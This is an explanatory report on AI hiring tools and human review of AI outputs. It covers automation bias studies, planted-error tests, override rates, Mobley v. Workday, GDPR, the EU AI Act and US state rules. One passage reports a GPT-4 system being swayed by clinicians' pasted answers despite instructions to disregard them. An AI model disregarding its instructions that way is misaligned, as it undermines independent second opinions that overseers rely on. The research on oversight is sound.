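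Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. If several models gave a similar weight to a trait such as willingness to take risks, one poor session could lower her score on all of them. Forty-two models served positions at more than one employer. An applicant who applied to two employers that shared a model got exactly the same score from both, though she probably thought she was getting a second chance.

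Bommasani and colleagues argue that a shared vendor causes the extra rejections. As evidence, they point out that rejections in Kline's experiment followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who never communicate will tend to reject the same weak ones.

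This effect can be large. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and four recruiters each reject 30% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones. Each recruiter still rejects 50% overall, but all four reject 0.8% of the strong applicants and 24% of the weak ones, or 12.4% of all applicants. That is about twice the 6.25% in the simple calculation and more than the 10% in the pymetrics data, even though these recruiters share no software. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality, so the pattern could come from a harmful shared vendor or from separate recruiters who agreed about applicants.

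When Bommasani and colleagues ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs in different places and industries. In a simulation limited to more plausible applications, people had to apply to 25 positions to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

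*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) contains an objection to the idea that a shared ranking shuts people out. If four firms each have one vacancy and use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant. She is then unavailable, so the second hires the next person, and so on. The applicant in fourth place gets a job even though three firms preferred someone else.

The objection holds when the number of jobs is fixed, but not when every firm uses the same fixed cut-off, as the pymetrics labels do. Someone who scores 0.43 gets "do not recommend" even if all the higher-scoring applicants have taken other jobs. An employer that runs out of recommended applicants could go back to the others, and the labels would then exclude fewer people than they seem to. We can't tell from the pymetrics data how often this happened.

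Sharing an algorithm also changes the risk for a whole racial group. Suppose each hiring algorithm has a 10% chance of being biased against Black applicants. If 90 employers use separate algorithms, about nine of the algorithms will probably be biased, and a Black applicant can still get a fair assessment at the other 81 employers. If all 90 share one algorithm, there is a 90% chance that no employer's assessments are biased and a 10% chance that all of them are. If all are biased, applying to another of these employers wouldn't help, which gives applicants a reason to challenge the vendor, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have done.

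## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review is meant to stop a wrong output before it harms anyone, whether a recruiter is reviewing a biased ranking or a judge is reading a clerk's draft. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US proposals on government AI. Whether review works depends on what the reviewer knows, what her job allows her to do, and how careful she is.

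### What a reviewer needs

Human review helps most when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as a patient's fever that wasn't in the data given to a scan-reading program. Otherwise, she has to judge the same evidence well enough to improve on the system. She also needs time to check the outputs, the skill to recognize wrong ones, and the power to overrule them. The subpostmasters wrongly accused on Horizon's evidence knew they hadn't taken any money, but they had no power to correct the software's figures.

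A reviewer corrects an error only if she opens the file, spots the error and overrules the system, so a weakness at any step limits the value of the others. Suppose an insurance reviewer has time to open half of the files she signs, spots 60% of the errors in those files, and overrules the system on 80% of the errors she spots. She corrects 24% of all errors. Training that helped her spot 90% would raise this to 36%. Enough time to open every file would raise it to 48% without any training. But reviewers often lack time. Ben Green, a professor of public policy, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

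Reviewers' skill helps less than one might hope. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all made correct to build the product's reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
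|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital with a good system could easily fail to notice which of its radiologists could catch a mistake. Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

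*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. Qazi's first trial had no group without advice, so it couldn't show this.

### Green's objection

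In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be "meaningful". Meaningful oversight usually requires an official to understand the algorithm, feel free to override it and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't reliably do this. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations.

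Green's other objection is that a requirement for human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. The Loomis case fits this pattern. Wisconsin hadn't validated COMPAS on its own offenders, but its Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores as long as they read a list of warnings. If judges can't correct for the faults the warnings describe, the warnings mainly help keep COMPAS in use.

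Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then have a say before an agency could adopt the system. Walter similarly wants people to monitor AI only in uses where human monitoring has been shown to prevent harm.

The best evidence for keeping reviewers comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't use, and had some power to act on it.

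The Allegheny staff did not catch every error, and one hotline can't show that review works elsewhere, but it does show that Green's first objection has exceptions, which may be predictable. Walter's rule also has a gap, because if nobody has tested whether reviewers help, removing them leaves the system to act alone, and often nobody has tested that either. It would be safer to keep the reviewers while testing whether they help, without telling the public that they make the system safe.

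### People, AI systems and combinations

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, which is how human review usually works.

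The studies measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

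Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was equally accurate on all three.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A simple calculation supports this. If people and the AI made errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would score 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. Participants came within 5 points of that score on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews. They could have improved on the AI's answers on the reviews, but they couldn't tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

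In these experiments, staff review did the most harm when the AI system outperformed the staff. Employers have the most reason to buy such systems, so review may not remain a safeguard as AI improves.

However, the experiments could understate the value of review at work. If a study gives the person and the AI the same image, it can't measure what a doctor learns by talking to the patient. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. A pharmacist who wrongly changes four harmless recommendations and catches one fatal overdose has lowered the system's accuracy, but most hospitals would still want her to review its recommendations. Comparing the human-AI team with whichever of the two did better alone in each experiment also sets the standard slightly too high, since the better performer may have been partly lucky.

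### Newer evidence

Most of those experiments predate the spread of LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than before, but the intervals overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so there is much less evidence on whether people improve on the AI than the number of papers suggests.

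AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A better reason to believe the main result is that it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

The new analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. In the earlier analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could easily have been due to chance. Dividing tasks this way is still worth testing. For example, an insurer could have the software gather the records and a nurse phone the patient, instead of asking the nurse to approve a finished recommendation.

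Experience with a system may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains in studies that gave this feedback and with losses in studies that didn't. The reanalysis compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But it fits Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they got feedback and were paid for accuracy. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, so they may be less likely to catch an AI's errors.

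### Rating the advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a way to warn doctors about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

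According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be tiny, or about as large as the 14-point drop in physicians' scores that planted errors caused in the team's first trial. The researchers posted the results in June 2026 and plan to release the data when a journal publishes the study. The main result combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the three with planted errors. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of ChatGPT's test results.

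It is unclear whether the ratings improved the physicians' judgement. A red light may prompt a physician to reread the patient's history, so that she uses her judgement where it is most needed. But she may also stop reading when she sees a green light, and so defer to the three raters instead of to ChatGPT. Either response would raise scores as long as the lights were mostly right. Researchers could test for deference to the raters by putting green lights on some wrong recommendations and checking whether physicians did worse than those who saw no lights.

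Deferring to the raters could still be an improvement. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 15 of those and for 10 of the 80 that are right. A doctor with time to check 25 recommendations thoroughly would find about 5 errors if she chose at random, and 15 if she checked the red ones. She would still miss the 5 errors that the raters found convincing, which may also be the ones she is most likely to accept.

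The raters probably had an easier task in the trial than they would in a hospital. GPT-5.1 helped to rate ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but people had planted the errors in them. In a hospital it would be checking its own mistakes, as Claude was when a lawyer asked it to correct a brief it had written. The other two models may make some of the same mistakes, since LLMs are trained on similar text. Before relying on the light, a hospital should therefore measure how often it turns red for the system's real errors.

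### Answering first

Another remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Their 199 online participants had to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer that chose software based on staff preferences might reject the safest version.

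A 2026 trial in *npj Digital Medicine* gives less support to having clinicians answer before they consult the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group gave their own answers before consulting the AI, and the other saw the AI's analysis first. The system could also compare the clinician's reasoning with its own and point out disagreements.

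| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 10 points. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

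The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show that seeing the AI first helps doctors catch them. GPT-4 alone scored higher than clinicians did, whether they saw its analysis before or after answering. When an AI outperforms its users, an arrangement that encourages them to copy it will tend to raise their scores, but could do the most harm when the AI fails. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

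Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI seemed to copy the clinicians. They compared 29 cases in which the clinician answered first with 29 in which the AI did. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of the clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. The clinicians had pasted their answers into the chat, and those answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had been told to disregard them. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore record her answer where the AI can't read it.

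Committing to an answer first also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will look at the case again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

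Xu's dermatology study also found no significant difference in final accuracy between the two orders. The strongest reason to have reviewers answer first may be that an employer can then measure whether they improve on the system.

### Planted errors as a test

Researchers study doctors by planting errors, and an employer could test its reviewers the same way. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they missed one.

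Planted errors are most useful when real ones are rare. If a reviewer checks 2,000 outputs a month and 1 in 500 is wrong, she will see about four errors. If she catches three, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%, even if her employer knows about all four. If the employer plants 40 more and she catches 30 of them, the range narrows to about 60% to 86%.

Planting 40 errors would make errors 11 times as common, which would give the reviewer a better reason to keep checking. Her success rate would then measure how well she works when she expects to be tested, and it might fall if the tests stopped.

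Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. A law firm that inserts invented cases into draft briefs will find out whether its lawyers look up citations, but not whether they would notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before the brief reaches a court. In a hospital, using old cases with known diagnoses would be safer than giving false advice to a doctor who is treating a patient.

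This kind of test can work even in hiring. An employer could change the label on some strong applications from "recommend" to "do not recommend", see whether recruiters still choose them, and restore the labels before rejecting anyone. This would show whether the recruiters read the applications, though not whether they pick good workers.

### Counting overrides

Counting how often reviewers override a system is much easier than measuring how many of its errors they catch. But a low override rate can mean either that the system rarely needs correcting or that inattentive reviewers are letting errors through. If reviewers at two hospitals each check 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and override 20, both hospitals have a 2% override rate, but one may have an excellent system and the other inattentive reviewers.

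| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 150 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 18 | 18 |
| Overrides that created an error | 2 | 2 |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 134 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 2%, and 90% of the overrides were right at each, so neither figure distinguishes them. They differ in how many errors are among the 980 outputs that reviewers accepted at each. If independent doctors examined a random sample of 200 accepted outputs from each hospital, they would probably find about 27 errors at Hospital B and none or one at Hospital A. At ten minutes per output, each sample would take about 33 hours.

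A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors either. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters rejected about a quarter of the better system's recommendations and ended up less accurate than the system.

Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who handle similar cases from the same system. If cases are assigned at random, and one reviewer overrides 8% of outputs while another overrides 0.5%, they can't both be right about when to intervene. A sudden fall in one reviewer's rate is worth investigating if neither the system nor the mix of cases has changed. She may have learned to trust a good system, or she may be checking less carefully because she has twice as many files to review.

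An employer will learn less from the override rate if it turns the rate into a target. A maximum discourages reviewers from correcting errors, as the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth's 1% target did. A minimum gives reviewers a reason to override the system even when they have found nothing wrong.

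## Who answers for an automated verdict?

When a reviewer signs off on an AI system's output without catching an error, the person harmed may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility. Suppose software wrongly labels an applicant "do not recommend" and a recruiter rejects her. The vendor points out that the employer made the decision. The employer replies that the label was only advice and that a recruiter reviewed it. The recruiter who clicked "reject" had 300 files to get through that day and no say in the choice of software.

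In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in the recruiter's position often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, even though a light in the control room had suggested that a valve was shut when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut the valve.

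Some people who sign off on an automated output deserve blame for its errors. Courts are mostly right to fine lawyers for citing invented cases, because the lawyers could easily have checked them. Who could have prevented the error with reasonable effort is a better test of responsibility than whose name is on the decision. The recruiter might have opened a few more files, but her employer could also have reduced the number she had to review. Only the vendor can easily find out whether its software makes the same mistake at hundreds of companies. If the recruiter takes all the blame, neither the employer nor the vendor has much reason to change anything.

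Contracts can also separate control from responsibility. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* describes a "liability squeeze", in which courts hold vendors responsible for more while vendors' contracts shift the risk to their customers. An employer might then have to pay for the faults of a model it can't inspect.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on vendors' responsibility concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use for personnel, payroll and purchasing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. He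 alleges that one job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the company offering it, and that he received a rejection less than an hour after applying for another at 12:55 a.m.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. If each application has a 5% chance of success, all hundred will fail only 0.6% of the time, but at a 1% chance they will all fail 37% of the time. Odds that low are plausible, since the average position in the pymetrics data drew more than 2,000 applications. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, because she was only deciding whether the case could continue. Workday later argued that Mobley and the others who had joined him lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs, and had received some interviews or offers.

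Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Lin disagreed that it fell outside the law's definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of one. She held that a company can become an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. It doesn't matter whether the company does this with people or software.

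She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule and the spreadsheet only applied it. Mobley alleges that Workday's software takes part in the choice by recommending some people and rejecting others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This is the best argument for her ruling, because without that ruling an employer and a vendor could divide a decision so that neither was responsible for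 it.

However, Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, which the law defines as a business that regularly "procures" workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley found the job advertisements himself and encountered Workday only after deciding to apply, so Workday was screening applicants rather than finding them.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact, in which a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported Mobley, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class* (2025) reports that the guidance the agency relied on was later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, which has made private lawsuits like Mobley's more important.

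### Thousands of applicants in one case

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that they shared a central issue, because Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. One set of evidence could show, for all of them, whether that AI disadvantages people over 40.

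Workday replied that nobody could belong to the group because it doesn't recommend applicants. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations". She also noted that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as someone Workday declined to recommend, even if a person at the employer then made the decision.

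Lin thought the common question was the same however much weight each employer gave the ratings. That makes sense for deciding whom to notify, but a biased rating does more harm when employers give it more weight. Suppose software recommends 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones. If recruiters interview exactly the people it recommends, older applicants are two-thirds as likely as younger ones to get an interview. If recruiters follow it for half the applicants and toss a coin for the rest, the interview rates are 55% and 45%, so older applicants are about four-fifths as likely. If recruiters ignore it, the gap disappears. Evidence about whether recruiters defer to the software could therefore affect how much Workday owes, if it owes anything.

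The certification was preliminary. Its only immediate effect was to let applicants receive notice of the case and decide whether to join, and more than 15,000 joined.

In March 2026, Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. She also refused Workday's request to appeal the age claim immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

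On 22 June, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its Californian headquarters. The law could therefore apply to a vendor in California when its software discriminates against applicants elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) says Lin dismissed the four plaintiffs' racial discrimination claim. But Duane Morris, which cites the order page by page, says she dismissed only a new race claim that one plaintiff had added without permission.

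In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says most customers never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

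If customers use the software in very different ways, there may be no single policy to judge. But if Workday wins on this point, the 15,000 applicants would have to sue separately. If a statistical analysis of the software cost $200,000, they could split it for about $13 each, but almost none of them could afford it alone. One applicant's rejections also can't show how the software treats a whole age group.

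Lin plans to hear arguments about the class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU addresses this problem through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

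The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person click "reject". European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but an outsider can rarely tell how carefully that person reviewed the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

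The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank couldn't give one and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

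This is close to a legal test for de facto authority, because it depends on whose answer stands in practice rather than on who signs. It could matter for hiring in Europe if employers reject almost everyone whom a vendor's software labels "do not recommend". But SCHUFA ran its own database, whereas a hiring vendor might handle applicants' data only on an employer's instructions, in which case the employer would have the duties under Article 22.

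The court gave no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement may not be enough to show it, since judges in Dane County usually agreed with a risk tool that barely changed their decisions. A better test would be how often a bank refuses applicants who have a low score but an otherwise good file. If it refuses nearly all of them, the score determines the outcome for them, even if the bank reads the files of high-scoring applicants carefully.

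### The explanation owed

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a person can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer as unable to afford it. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

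An explanation like this could help an applicant a great deal. If she learns that the software would have recommended her had she graduated ten years later, she has evidence of age discrimination. If she learns that it would have recommended her had she taken more risks in an online game, she knows what counted against her, but not whether taking risks has anything to do with the job.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that filter job applications. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak protection, since even physicians trained to evaluate LLM output did worse when that output contained planted errors. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output,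 which should help more if their employer gives them time to do so.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human made the final decision. It covers only listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It does not cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device, which excludes many diagnostic programs.

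The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### US state and city rules

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the states and cities that regulate AI in hiring do so in different ways. The Connecticut entry comes from Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

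| Rule | Start | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Requires a yearly bias audit and notice to candidates |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated systems and to vendors acting as agents; employers must keep records for four years |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect and requires notice |
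| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | Bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims |
| California, privacy regulations | January 2027 | Require notice and access to information where technology replaces human decisions |

Mills calls the Connecticut provision the strictest of its kind in any state. It may change less than this suggests, because federal discrimination law already applied to employers who delegated their decisions to others. Illinois's notice requirement may help applicants more, since they have to know that an employer used AI before they can complain about it.

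New York City's law also requires notice, but it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them. In December 2025, a state audit found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that the city had already reviewed, where the city had identified only one.

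California's privacy regulations have a similar limit. They don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. That is a sensible description of real oversight, but usually only the employer will have evidence of whether it took place. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that included a right to appeal to a human where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it.

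### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software vendor whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This 1970 law covers companies that compile reports on people for purposes such as lending and hiring. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the two claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and that employers often discarded low scorers before anyone read their applications. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, so Eightfold should have told applicants about the scores and let them dispute errors.

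The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the software was biased, only that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without following the steps the law requires. This is much easier to prove than disparate impact, for which they would need data on how the software treated different groups. The law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 10,000 applicants could claim between $1 million and $10 million.

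Eightfold denies the allegations. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that, according to a company spokesperson, Eightfold uses only information from candidates and employers and doesn't scrape social media. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling software in which customers store personal data. That objection is good if Eightfold only helps employers sort their own files, but much weaker if it adds information about an applicant that neither she nor the employer supplied, since that is what a credit bureau does. Federal guidance from 2024 supported the applicants' view of hiring scores, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

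Even if the applicants win, a right to dispute errors mainly helps people whose records are wrong. It would have helped the woman whose opioid score included her dogs' prescriptions, had it applied to her. An applicant whose record is accurate could still score low because the software gives too much weight to a gap in her employment. Eric Loomis had the same problem, because he could check his answers but not how COMPAS weighted them.

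### What a right to contest is worth

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know that software influenced it. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that, according to experts, this may be why so few lawsuits have been filed over employers' use of AI screening. Even when someone does sue, an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions that Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) describe in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*.

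Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 job applicants. If 20% of them know that an employer used it, 10% of those ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 30% of the errors she sees, only 6 rejections are reversed. Telling every applicant about the software would raise this to 30, if those told are just as likely to ask for a review, while doubling the reviewer's success rate would raise it only to 12.

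The second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first. If she sees "do not recommend" at the top of the file, she has the same reason to defer as her colleague did, and she also knows that her colleague agreed with the label. The GDPR entitles some people to human intervention, but doesn't require the reviewer to judge the case without seeing the score. A fairer review would hide the label and the first decision until the new reviewer had recorded her own opinion, and would let the applicant add information the software never had.

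Some mistakes are also harder to correct if they are discovered late. A bank can still approve a loan a month after wrongly refusing it, but an employer that has filled the vacancy usually can't give the job to an applicant it wrongly rejected, so she may get only a promise to consider her next time.
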